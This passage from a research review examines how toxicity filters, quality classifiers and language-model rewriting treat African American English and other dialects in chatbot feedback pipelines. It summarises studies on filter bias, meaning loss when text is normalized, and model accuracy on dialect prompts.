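Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text. Topic may explain this, because Lucy and colleagues found that some quality classifiers behave like topic filters, and many of the web pages labeled AAE are about music, which Wikipedia covers at length. Other filters with Wikipedia among their good examples did score AAE lower, so a team can't tell from a filter's reference text how it will treat dialect and has to test the filter it plans to use.

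### What the blocklist got right

The blocklist also removed text that AAE speakers might want removed. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics to judge a sample of C4 documents. The annotators found AAE text stereotyped, or inappropriate for a language model to generate, more often in the unfiltered version of C4 than in the filtered one. Even after filtering, they judged 28.9% of the AAE text inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes.

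Of the filtered documents with AAE features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of those didn't seem to come from a person. The documents included song lyrics and company posts, such as one that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". Switching the filter off would bring back imitations of AAE along with real AAE, and a model that learned from the imitations could produce a caricature of the dialect.

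This is a real argument for filtering, though the evidence for it is thin. The annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a text sounded native, but their agreement was no better than chance on stereotypes (a kappa of −0.02) and only 0.19 on appropriateness. AAE speakers themselves disagree about whether a text demeans them, and a list of forbidden words is a poor way to decide.

### Current moderation models

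Tests of newer models on dialect are still scarce. Many developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that researchers generally evaluate these models by language and not by local variety.

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, an older classifier still in wide use, on 10,000 tweets labeled as African American English (AAE) and 10,000 labeled as standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. But the two sets covered different topics, and nobody checked which tweets were offensive. The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the difference.

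Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, avoided the first of these problems with a paired-text test. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators, roughly half of them harmful, into five dialects of English, and compared how three text filters handled each version. The table gives the share of prompts each filter flagged.

| Filter | Harmless, standard | Harmless, AAE | Harmful, standard | Harmful, AAE |
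|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T (open) | 15.6% | 32.4% | 71.6% | 88.1% |
| LatentGuard (open) | 3.8% | 8.1% | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.2% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 26.9% |

NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in standard English, and it flagged 43.8% of harmless prompts in Chicano English. It flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in standard English, so the bias doesn't affect every dialect. OpenAI's service hardly ever flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed slightly more harmful prompts in AAE. If a team is mainly worried about losing harmless complaints, its choice of filter could matter more than any later correction.

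Kim and colleagues also tested whether the filters were reacting only to unusual text. They added typos to the standard prompts until the embeddings were as far from the originals as those of the dialect versions. The typos changed the share of harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged by less than half a percentage point, so the filter was reacting to something specific in the dialect versions.

Grammar may not have caused the penalty, though. GPT-5.4 turned an "unmade bed" into an "unmade bed all messed up" in one example and made an exhausted boy "tired as hell" in another. These rewrites add slang and mild swearing as well as dialect, and no AAE speakers checked them. The test shows that the open filters penalize this mixture, which a casual complaint might also contain, but it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of register.

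The same study suggests that adding a little dialect to a filter's training data can reduce this bias. When Kim and colleagues retrained the NSFW-T type of classifier on standard English alone, its false-alarm rates on dialect and standard prompts differed by 11.5 points on average. With dialect in just 1% of the training examples, the difference fell below 0.2 points. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, so real AAE, which varies more, would probably need more examples. Still, a team that trains its own filter has little reason to leave dialect out.

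Guard models also flag some of the same text as the old word lists. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four pretraining filters and three guard models on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two of the guard models agreed moderately with the blocklist used for C4, with a kappa of about 0.5, and the third agreed less. Some agreement is expected, because both should flag explicit sexual content. But two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guard models flagged. The sample of 500 deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably lower. The study didn't test dialect.

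### How small losses add up

A message has to pass every filter in the pipeline to reach training. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each is the share of messages a filter keeps, out of those that reach it.

| Filter | Standard messages kept | Dialect messages kept |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 98% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 97% | 88% |
| Quality | 95% | 85% |
| All three | 90% | 67% |

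The last row is the product of the three above it, 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 for standard messages and 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 0.67 for dialect ones. No filter's pass rates for the two groups differ by more than ten points, so a team that reviewed the filters one at a time might accept each. Together they remove about a third of the dialect messages and a tenth of the standard ones.

Much of this would be hard to see in the composition of the final dataset. If dialect messages made up 10% of the feedback at the start, they would make up about 7.6% at the end. Because that shift looks minor, the team should calculate retention rates for each group.

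Multiplying the pass rates is correct only if the team measures each filter on the messages that the earlier ones let through. If it tests each filter separately on the full set, the share that survives depends on how much the filters overlap. With the dialect figures above, that share could be anywhere from 63%, if no message fails two filters, to 85%, if every message that fails one of the more lenient filters also fails the strictest. Some overlap is likely, since Lucy and colleagues found that Wikipedia perplexity and a language identifier ranked website topics in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86. The simplest solution is to run the whole pipeline and count the messages that remain.

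### From web pages to complaints

The mechanisms should carry over to feedback, since a classifier that treats "he nice" as a sign of toxicity will do so wherever the sentence appears. The effects may be larger or smaller, though, because complaints differ from web pages.

Chat messages are much shorter than articles. In the school newspapers that Gururangan and colleagues studied, opinion pieces scored nine points higher on quality for each doubling of length, and five points lower if they used *I* or *you*. The complaint about the appointments has 23 words and is in the first person. If the same relationship held for chat messages, which nobody has tested, the complaint would score about 35 points below a 368-word article because of its length alone. A quality classifier built for web pages is therefore poorly suited to scoring complaints in any variety of English.

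Simple length rules can do even more damage. *Artificial Impressions* (2025), a study of how language models form impressions of users, dropped chat messages of fewer than ten words. That was reasonable for its purpose, but in a feedback pipeline the same rule would delete "Why you talking to me like a lawyer" and "Quit fixing how I talk". It would also delete the standard English versions of these complaints, so it is unfair to dialect speakers only if they complain more briefly or have more to complain about.

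There is little direct evidence on short texts. Deas and colleagues ran their 16 filters on AAE tweets, which averaged about 20 words, but compared them with AAE lyrics and interview transcripts, not with tweets in standard English. The results therefore can't show whether the gap between dialects widens or narrows as texts get shorter.

Angry complaints are also likely to contain more swearing than most web pages, and filters vary in how they handle it. The documentation for Detoxify, a popular open toxicity classifier, warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", as Hartmann and colleagues point out. By contrast, Sabadin and colleagues report that four hate-speech detectors tested in 2021 correctly classified almost all harmless profanity but wrongly flagged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. A team that wants to keep angry complaints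 should therefore choose a filter that detects hatred or threats rather than rudeness.

Swearing could lead a filter to remove more messages from one group than another even if the filter itself were fair. If a chatbot misunderstood AAE speakers more often, for example, they would have more reason to get angry, and a filter that removed every angry message, in any dialect, would remove more of theirs. A paired-text test wouldn't reveal this because it doesn't measure how often each group has cause to complain.

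Toxicity filters may also remove complaints about bias. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. A user who objects to a stereotype about Black people usually has to name the group and may have to quote the stereotype.

The biggest difference between complaints and web pages is how developers use them. Developers remove toxic pages from pretraining data largely because a model learns to write like the text it is trained on. They rarely train a model to imitate complaints, so the case for strict toxicity filtering is weaker for complaints than for web pages. The annotators who found some AAE web text inappropriate were also judging whether a model should generate it, which is hardly relevant to a user's message.

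Filtering is still useful because some messages are spam or pure abuse, and paid labelers may have to read whatever remains. But a team can use the toxicity score to sort messages instead of deleting them. If a user swears at the chatbot and adds "this answer wrong", the team can hide the swearing from labelers who would rather not see it and still count the answer as a failure.

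## Rewriting feedback into standard English

Even when a complaint passes the filters, teams may rewrite it in standard English before using it for training. They do this because many tools, and some paid labelers, handle standard English better than other varieties. The rewritten version usually reads so smoothly that nobody thinks to compare it with the original.

Four methods are available, and each can change more of the text than the last. The table shows how each might change an invented complaint about a medication app, "It be givin me da wrong dose."

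| Method | What it can change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling normalization | Spelling | It be giving me the wrong dose. |
| Grammar correction | Forms that look like errors | It is giving me the wrong dose. |
| Rule-based dialect conversion | Constructions on a list | It keeps giving me the wrong dose. |
| Rewriting by a language model | Anything | The dosage information provided is incorrect. |

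A stronger rewriting method doesn't always lose more meaning. In "It be giving me the wrong dose", the grammar corrector changes "be" to "is", which loses the fact that the fault recurs, while the dialect rule changes it to "keeps", which preserves that fact. A language model might also write "It keeps giving me the wrong dose", but a team has to check everything it writes because it can change any part of the text.

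### Spelling

A spelling normalizer replaces each word missing from its dictionary with a likely word that is in it. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which collected many of the AAE tweets used in later research, checked tweet vocabulary against a list of 627,685 words. The list lacked 79.1% of the words strongly associated with African American tweets and 58.2% of those strongly associated with white ones. A normalizer would therefore find more to change in AAE, but these figures don't show how much of an average message it would change, because they count distinct words and ignore how often people use them.

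Some of those changes would be wrong. "Finna" means "about to", but a normalizer that doesn't have the word in its dictionary could change it to "finny", which is one letter away and means "having fins". Other changes, such as replacing "da" with "the", would keep the literal meaning.

Spelling also affects what readers think of the writer. Novelists have long used spellings like "wuz", which sounds the same as "was", to make a character seem uneducated. A labeler may draw the same conclusion about a user who types "wuz", so normalizing the spelling could protect that user from a prejudiced reading. But the normalizer may also shorten "sooo" or put "NOW" into lower case, which removes signs of how strongly the user feels.

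African American English (AAE) has no official spelling. When AAE speakers in Atlanta checked the dialect rules in *VALUE* (2022), a project that converts standard English test sentences into AAE, some of them suggested writing "dey're" where the researchers had used another form. A team that writes its own AAE examples should ask speakers how they would spell them.

### Grammar correction and dialect rules

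Developers often train grammar correctors on language learners' essays with the errors marked. A learner who writes "it be wrong" probably means "it is wrong", so the correction suits that writer. When an AAE speaker writes it, the same correction replaces a grammatical sentence with one that means something else.

Dialect rules can do better here because they start from a description of the dialect. A rule could rewrite "it be giving", which uses the habitual *be*, as "it keeps giving". But most published rules run in the opposite direction. *VALUE* turns standard English into AAE, and a team can't simply reverse its rules, because two standard forms may end up as the same AAE form. For example, "It be ready tomorrow" can be "It'll be ready tomorrow" with the *'ll* dropped. A rule that always treated *be* as habitual would turn this statement about tomorrow into one about a routine.

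### A pipeline for Greek dialects

Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules*, faced the same difficulty with regional Greek proverbs. Speakers of northern dialects raise unstressed *o* to *u* and unstressed *e* to *i*, and they drop some vowels that were already *u* or *i*. Because they don't always do so, nobody can tell from a *u* alone whether the standard word has *o*. The researchers therefore wrote rules only for patterns where the answer was almost certain. One rule changes the word *u* to *o* when the next word ends in unstressed *-us*.

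There are 14 such replacement rules across three dialect groups. After applying them, the pipeline sends the text to a language model with the name of the region, instructions and three worked examples of features that the rules can't handle safely. The instructions tell the model to keep the style, not to make the text more official, and to replace a word only if standard Greek lacks it. Dimakis and colleagues added these instructions because the models tended to treat dialect as a sign of informality and to answer in overly formal Greek. The models also replaced words that the dialect and the standard share.

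Without the rules, the model rewrote the proverb "God and the neighbour" as "Neither God nor the neighbour", which is good Greek but means the opposite. The northern form of "the" in the proverb looks like the start of the standard Greek word for "neither".

Three native Greek speakers rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for form (how fluent and free of dialect they were) and for how well they kept the original meaning and style.

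| Setup | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with rules | 4.68 | 4.62 |
| GPT-4o without rules | 4.46 | 4.26 |
| Llama 3.1-70B with rules | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1-70B without rules | 2.52 | 2.34 |

For GPT-4o, the rules improved meaning more than form. The two Llama setups also used different examples in their prompts, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the rules. The speakers rated a small sample of proverbs, 27 judging by the statistics in the paper's appendix. Dimakis and colleagues acknowledge that their raters weren't native speakers of every dialect and may have missed subtle meanings.

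The pipeline failed mostly on dialect words with no related word in standard Greek. The rules couldn't handle those, so the model had to rely on context. An AAE speaker's "That's cap" would cause the same problem for a model that hadn't seen the expression in training, because nothing in the spelling of "cap" suggests "a lie".

Normalization also removed most of the evidence of where a proverb came from. A classifier that predicted the region from the text had an F1 score of 0.33 on the original proverbs and 0.13 on the normalized ones, where 1 is the maximum. The researchers wanted this because they were interested in the proverbs' content, and they found more sensible groupings of regions once the dialect was gone. But a team that keeps only normalized feedback can no longer use the text to find out whether dialect speakers are getting worse answers.

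Building something similar for AAE feedback looks feasible. Dimakis and colleagues needed roughly the knowledge found in a comparative grammar, and linguists have described AAE far more thoroughly than many Greek dialects. Complaints would be harder to rewrite than proverbs in one respect, because only the user knows what a complaint was supposed to say, whereas people can often recognise a proverb even when its wording is slightly off.

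### Two complaints about a dose

The grammar of AAE predicts which rewrites will change the meaning. Suppose someone tracking a child's medicine with a chatbot types "It be giving me the wrong dose." The habitual *be* means that the fault has happened several times.

"It is giving me the wrong dose" can describe a recurring fault too, but it can equally describe a single wrong answer on the screen now. If the chatbot gave a dose on Monday, on Wednesday and today, the original is evidence against some or all of those answers, but a labeler who reads only the rewrite may mark just today's as bad. "It keeps giving me the wrong dose" would preserve the meaning that the fault recurs.

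Suppose the user types "It been wrong." This could be the remote-past *been*, meaning that the dose has been wrong for a long time and still is, or it could be close to standard "It's been wrong". On both readings, the error began before now.

Rewriting the complaint as "It was wrong" places the fault in the past and can suggest that the problem is over. If the chatbot has just given a new dose, a labeler could think the user means that the old answer was wrong and the new one is right. The training pair would then mark as preferred the answer the user was complaining about. "It has been wrong" is safer because it fits both readings, and the rewriting tool can add a note that the user may have meant "for a long time".

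Partly converting negative concord to standard English can be worse than leaving it alone. If a rule turns "it don't never fix nothing" into "it doesn't never fix anything", one negative too many remains, and a strict reader could take the result to mean "it sometimes fixes something".

### Sarcasm, swearing and urgency

Rewriting can also remove information from a message that contains no dialect at all. Take three more constructed messages to the same chatbot.

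Rewriting sarcastic feedback into standard English can change its meaning. A user might write, "Oh great, it forgot her allergy again. Love that for me." A neutral version, "It forgot her allergy", loses the sarcasm and the word "again", which shows that the error was repeated. A literal version would be worse, because it might start with "I am pleased that" and make the complaint look like praise. The extraction pipeline that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built drops praise, so it would drop this complaint too.

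A user who writes "Screw this, I'm calling the damn pharmacy" has given up on the chatbot, which is a very clear rejection. Rewriting the message as "I will contact the pharmacy" leaves only a plan, which a labeler might even read as following the chatbot's advice.

Rewriting a request can change which of two answers a labeler prefers. For example, "NEED THE MAX DOSE NOW she already took 2" might become "Please provide the maximum dose. She has already taken two." The rewrite keeps all the facts but changes the standard for a good answer. An answer that opens with three paragraphs on the history of the drug seems merely long-winded as a reply to the polite version, but is a serious failure as a reply to the original.

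Removing some of the anger from feedback can be reasonable. Many training methods record only which answer was better, and a labeler who can identify that doesn't need the anger. Anger is also a poor measure of how serious a fault is, since some people swear over a misplaced comma and others report a dangerous dose politely. But a rewriting tool would have to remove the emotion while keeping words that convey facts, such as "again", "already" and "three times". If a team wants to spare its labelers the swearing, masking the swear words is less risky than rewriting the sentence.

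### How models rewrite personal stories

The best measurements of how language models change register come from personal stories. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 first-person stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and included transcribed oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. Each model rewrote each story three times, once when told to improve it, once when told to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and once when told just to rewrite it.

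Van Nuenen then measured 13 features of style in the 2,700 rewrites. Under the "improve" instruction, each feature shifted in the same direction across all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The plain request to rewrite had slightly larger effects, so the word "improve" didn't cause the shift.

Asking the models to keep the author's voice helped only partly. The average effect size, which measures the change in a feature relative to its usual variation, fell from 1.11 to 0.76. Contractions returned to roughly their original level on average, but the models still cut pronouns and other small grammatical words. With Claude, the instruction made the stories more alike than the plain request to improve them did. Van Nuenen suggests that such prompts are better at stopping a model from adding flourishes than from removing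 things.

The models also cut words like "because" and "therefore", which matter a great deal in complaints. The instruction to preserve the voice reduced this effect by only 17%. A user who writes "That's wrong because I told you she's on blood thinners" is explaining why the answer is wrong. If a rewrite keeps both facts but drops "because", a labeler may not realise that the chatbot ignored something the user had already told it.

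Text that starts out informal seems to change most. Contractions fell far more in the oral histories (an effect of −1.15) than in the Reddit posts (−0.53) or the written recollections (−0.11). The article concludes that oral histories show the strongest effects, although its supplement ranks Reddit first on a group of features related to voice. The recollections, which were originally the most formal, changed least in both rankings. A typed complaint is closer to the Reddit posts, so it would probably change a good deal.

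Van Nuenen considers these changes to be mainly stylistic because the rewrites scored 0.84 to 0.90 for similarity to the originals on an embedding model. These scores are weak reassurance for feedback, since replacing "be" with "is" or dropping one "because" in a 244-word story would hardly change them.

Instructions to correct only the grammar don't fully solve the problem either. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, which the students had also revised themselves. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Under a grammar-only instruction, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the argument. It also removed the student's "perhaps". Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to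 56%, while the students' own revisions rarely changed any part of speech by more than 5%.

The design of the study probably exaggerates the effect. The models received an expert's comments on each essay, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix the grammar had a reason to change the argument too. Essays and stories also give a model more room to invent than a short complaint does. But the reversal happened in a single clause of a kind that is common in complaints.

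### How often a rewrite of AAE changes the meaning

The largest direct test on AAE is REAL-AAE, a dataset released in July 2026 with *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. The researchers collected AAE tweets of at least ten words and removed usernames, links and special characters such as emoji. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each tweet in standard English and then translate the result back into AAE. After discarding a few faulty outputs, they had 17,479 sets, each containing a tweet, its standard English rewrite and the translation back into AAE.

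The original tweets and their back-translations had an average similarity of 0.95 in an automatic comparison. This is a sensible check for large errors, but it can't show whether the intermediate standard English version kept the meaning. If Gemini turned "it be" into "it is" and then back into "it be", the two AAE versions would match perfectly.

Three native AAE speakers therefore compared a sample of the tweets with their standard versions. In the first version of the paper, they read 1,000 tweets, and for 83.0% of them all three agreed on whether the rewrite kept the meaning. A revised version reports 91.3% agreement on 2,000 tweets. The speakers could also agree that a rewrite had changed the meaning, so neither figure is the share of rewrites that kept it.

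The paper doesn't report that share, but its figures for the 1,000 tweets allow an estimate. Besides the 83.0%, it gives a kappa of 0.468. Treat the answers as either "same meaning" or not, and let p be the share of judgments that were "same meaning":

- When the three speakers split two to one, one pair out of three still agrees. Average agreement between pairs is therefore 0.830 + 0.170/3 ≈ 0.887.
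- Kappa equals (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). A kappa of 0.468 then requires a chance agreement of about 0.787.
- Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.787 when p is about 0.88.

So about 88% of the judgments were probably "same meaning", and in roughly one in eight the speaker thought the rewrite had changed or lost something. The same calculation gives 98% for whether a rewrite preserved the sentiment, which matches the paper's figure. The share is probably higher for the revised sample, since the speakers agreed more often.

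An older dataset shows similar results. In *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020), native AAE speakers judged that 90% of 156 standard English versions of AAE tweets kept the writer's intent, while people who switch between AAE and standard English judged that 95% did. The difference may be due to chance in such a small sample, but it suggests that a team should record which kind of speaker checked its rewrites.

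The errors are probably not random, so a rate around 10% may be too high even for purposes that could tolerate random errors. Many tweets contain no habitual *be* or stressed *been* and are easy to rewrite, so the mistakes may cluster in the sentences where AAE grammar carries the most information. None of these studies reports errors by grammatical feature, which a team would need to know before rewriting complaints about recurring faults. REAL-AAE also excludes short messages like "This answer wrong" because it has a ten-word minimum.

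### Different labels for the two versions

Many pipelines use a sentiment classifier to separate complaints from praise, and rewriting feedback can change how it is classified. REAL-AAE had six open-weight models label the AAE and standard English versions of every tweet as positive, neutral or negative. The models also judged whether the AAE or the standard continuation better followed the beginning of a tweet.

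| Model | Pairs with different sentiment labels | Chose the standard continuation after an AAE opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.1% | 36.6% |
| Phi-4-14B | 18.6% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 20.5% | 56.6% |
| Phi-3-Medium-14B | 22.0% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.2% | 55.5% |

The 53% cannot all be attributed to dialect. The paper also reports how often the original, the standard version and the back-translation all received the same label, and how often the original and standard versions matched when the two AAE versions did. These figures imply that Llama gave the two AAE versions, the original and the back-translation, the same label only about half the time. Its labels were therefore nearly as unstable within AAE as between AAE and standard English. Gemma labeled the two AAE versions alike well over 90% of the time, so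 its 15% is better evidence that the standard rewrite affected the labels. The study did not compare two standard paraphrases of the same tweet, which would show how much any rewording changes the labels.

The researchers also ran a smaller classifier built for tweets, whose results show the direction of the changes. It labeled 8,473 of the original tweets as negative. After rewriting, 1,205 of these (14%) became neutral or positive, while 920 others became negative. The total number of negative tweets changed little, but a team that collected complaints by sentiment would have ended up with a different set of messages. Positive labels rose by 31%, from 3,392 to 4,440.

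In 98% of their judgments, the AAE speakers said the rewrite preserved the sentiment, but the classifier changed its label for 19% of all pairs. Most of the changes must therefore come from how the classifier handles the wording. These figures don't show which label was right. The classifier may have misread harmless AAE as negative and labeled the standard version correctly, in which case rewriting helped. Or it may have missed a real complaint once the wording was milder. A team can label both versions and send the disagreements, about a fifth of the messages on these figures, to an AAE speaker.

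### A pull towards the standard

In the forced-choice results in the table, four models chose the standard continuation more often after an AAE opening, DeepSeek chose it close to 50% of the time, and Gemma usually chose the AAE continuation. On a smaller set of tweets that the researchers set aside for another experiment, all six models chose the standard version more often.

The paper's broader claim that all six models favor standard English is based on perplexity. The standard continuations were more predictable to every model, even after an AAE opening. Part of this difference probably has nothing to do with dialect, because Gemini wrote the standard continuations while people typed the AAE ones, and model-written text tends to be more predictable. Van Nuenen found that rewriting lowered the perplexity of personal stories by 5% to 23%, depending on the model. A fairer test would use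 human-written continuations for both AAE and standard English.

In one of the tweets, dialect, spelling and tone are hard to separate. It complains about a product, starting with the sarcastic "My Fone Kno Me So Well" and continuing, "When Im On Hold for less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp." In Gemini's version, the phone "will hang up". This keeps the complaint and removes the extra "p", but it also removes the capitals and changes "would" to "will". If a model predicts the tidier version more easily, any of these changes may be the reason.

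In all six models, the preference for standard English was strongest with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Negative concord is therefore a sensible construction to test first, although a preference for standard continuations doesn't prove that a model would mistranslate the AAE ones.

The researchers reduced the models' preference for standard English with activation steering. They took the average difference between a model's internal states for African American English (AAE) and standard text, and added it to four of the model's layers while it ran. With steering, Phi-4 chose AAE continuations after AAE openings 59% of the time, up from 39%. AAE speakers judged the steered models better at matching the writer's dialect in 73% of comparisons, and the unsteered models better in 10%.

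### Who can check a rewrite

A fluent reader of standard English is the wrong person to approve these rewrites, because they can't see the errors without the original and will have trouble seeing them even with it. Professional training doesn't necessarily help. Jones and colleagues tested Philadelphia court reporters on spoken AAE in 2019, and *Investigating African-American Vernacular English* cites their study as evidence that people who don't speak AAE often fail to show that they have understood it. Court reporters produce the official record of what a witness said, and a rewritten complaint may likewise be the only record that later stages of training use, though labelers work from written text they can reread.

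AAE speakers should therefore do the checking, and the questions they answer should be specific. "Does this mean the same?" invites a quick yes, since "it is giving me the wrong dose" is close enough for most conversations. A better form would show the original and the rewrite to different speakers, and ask both groups:

- Did this happen once or more than once?
- Is it still happening?
- Which of the chatbot's answers is the user rejecting?
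- What does the user want now, and how soon?

If the two groups give different answers, the rewrite has changed something that matters for training, even if its similarity score is high. A team would learn more from a few hundred complaints, chosen so that each important AAE construction appears often enough to measure, than from a large random sample in which most sentences are easy. The sample should also include angry and sarcastic messages in standard English, so that the team can separate damage to dialect from damage to register.

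The wording of the instructions matters too. The AAE speakers who helped design the questions for checking *VALUE*'s rules objected to the word "acceptability", a standard term in linguistics for whether a sentence sounds right to speakers of the language. It reminded them of the long history of people calling AAE incorrect. Asking whether they or somebody they know might say a sentence provides the same information without asking them to grade it.

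## Choosing between original, rewritten and paired text

Keeping a complaint as the user typed it is also risky, because a model or a labeler may misread it. A team might act on "It keeps giving me the wrong dose" but misunderstand "It be giving me the wrong dose". The best argument for normalization is that models handle standard English better, so rewriting a complaint may help a team act on one that it would otherwise have missed. The strength of this argument depends on how often models misread dialect and whether rewriting prevents those errors.

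### How much worse models do on dialect prompts

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to convert exam-style questions into six dialects by rule, and gave both versions to three models. They focus on the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. For African American English (AAE) and Singaporean English, accuracy on those questions fell by 5 to 17 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from Google users, and by 8 to 22 points on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. (The paper's text gives the ranges as 5 to 16 and 7 to 20.)

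The drops are much smaller when all the questions count. These are the changes for AAE, in percentage points:

| Test and model | All questions | Only those answered correctly in standard English |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, Gemma-2B | −3.6 | −14.1 |
| BoolQ, Mistral-7B | −2.8 | −8.1 |
| BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | −1.9 | −5.0 |
| MMLU, Gemma-2B | +0.1 | −15.6 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | −1.8 | −7.7 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o-mini | −2.3 | −7.7 |

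The middle column is the better estimate of the comprehension gap, because the figures in the right column start from 100% and can only fall. Any rewording, even within standard English, would make a model miss some questions it had guessed correctly. Gemma-2B scored 34% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. When the questions were in AAE, it lost about one in six of its correct answers and gained roughly as many new ones.

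Rule-generated dialect text probably understates that gap. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in logic, mathematics, programming and planning. The models' average score fell from 59.7% on the originals to 52.9% on the rewrites. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, mostly because its score on the planning problems fell from 78% to 31%. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its overall drop shrank to 4.3 points.

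Yang reran a revised version of these problems in 2026. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in AAE, and the other seven models lost between 1.5 and 5.7 points. In a set of smaller models, AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typos lowered it by at most 1.2. Correcting only the spelling of a complaint is therefore unlikely to close the gap.

None of these studies used complaints. Identifying which answer a user is rejecting is usually easier than planning a schedule, but a five-word complaint also gives a model less information than a long problem does.

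### When rewriting helps

The strongest evidence for normalization comes from Vietnamese. In *ViDia2Std*, Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026) collected Facebook comments from all 63 provinces Vietnam had at the time, had native speakers write standard versions, and trained models on the 13,657 pairs. They then used six systems to translate 600 dialect sentences into English, directly and after normalization. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated a dialect sentence meaning "My wife doesn't know you" as "I don't know where you are", but got it right once the sentence was in standard Vietnamese.

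A model judged whether each translation was acceptable. Normalization raised the acceptance rate for all six systems, from 11% to 22% for Microsoft and from 62% to 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best system. Across the 3,600 pairs of translations, 583 changed from unacceptable to acceptable and 252 changed from acceptable to unacceptable.

Ta and colleagues examined all 252 failures and attributed only 44 to the normalizer. In 118 cases the translation system mistranslated a correct standard sentence, and in 90 the judge had rated equivalent translations differently. They didn't check the 583 improvements in the same way, and some of those probably also come from inconsistent judging. Errors like the 118 would still affect a team that rewrites feedback, because a later tool can misread a complaint even when the rewrite is correct.

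Asking a model to rewrite the text itself is less promising. Lin and colleagues told models to rephrase each problem in standard English before answering. This generally improved scores, but models still scored lower on AAE problems with the extra step than on standard English problems without it, and the longer responses cost more.

Stronger models may also have less to gain. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the six translation systems, improved least. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 400 questions and other tasks that native speakers or long-term residents had rewritten into six regional dialects. Scores fell by 2.8 points on average. Mistral-7B lost 9.5 points on one central dialect, whereas GPT-4o lost no more than about two on any dialect. Dialect may not explain all of the loss, because reviewers judged that only 72.1%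 of the rewrites fully kept the meaning. Those rewrites went from the standard into dialect, but a team that pays dialect speakers to do the reverse should expect some errors too.

### Translating AAE before the model answers

Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems*, built a system that translates questions about privacy policies before answering them. It works in four steps:

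1. A model with a short description of the dialect translates the question into standard English.
2. A second model answers the translated question from the policy text.
3. The first model compares the answer with the user's original question.
4. If something is missing, the second model revises its answer, at most twice.

On one test, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.344 to 0.588 for questions in rural AAE and from 0.394 to 0.601 for questions in standard English. Most of the gain is therefore unrelated to dialect, and probably comes from the fuller instructions and the second look. The dialect-related gain is the narrowing of the gap between the two varieties, from 0.050 to 0.013. Software generated the dialect by rule, which may make it easier to translate back into standard English than AAE as people write it.

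Step 3, the comparison with the original question, raised the average score across dialects from 0.53 with translation alone to 0.59. The first model overrode 23% of the initial answers. Of those changes, 63% corrected an error and 24% introduced one. This check is possible only if the system keeps the original question.

Klisura and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their own system, which is that translating people's questions into standard English may reinforce the dominance of the standard and erase their dialect. The objection has limited force there because the system uses the translation temporarily and keeps the original question in use. It is much stronger against a training set that keeps only translations. A model trained on that set learns nothing about AAE from its users' feedback, so its successor will also need the translator, and the gap that justified translating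 will remain. The users can't object because they never see the translations.

### Training on varied text instead

Instead of rewriting messages, developers can train models on more kinds of English. Zhang and Yu compared the two approaches at Amazon. They trained a small model on 13,000 messages to human agents to identify what customers wanted, then tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite the training messages in a terse style ("paris next month. flights hotels?") and a formal one.

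| Change from the baseline | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on original, terse and formal messages together | +2.9% |
| Train on formal messages only | −1.8% |
| Train on terse messages only | −2.6% |
| Keep the baseline model, but rewrite the incoming messages | −1.9% |

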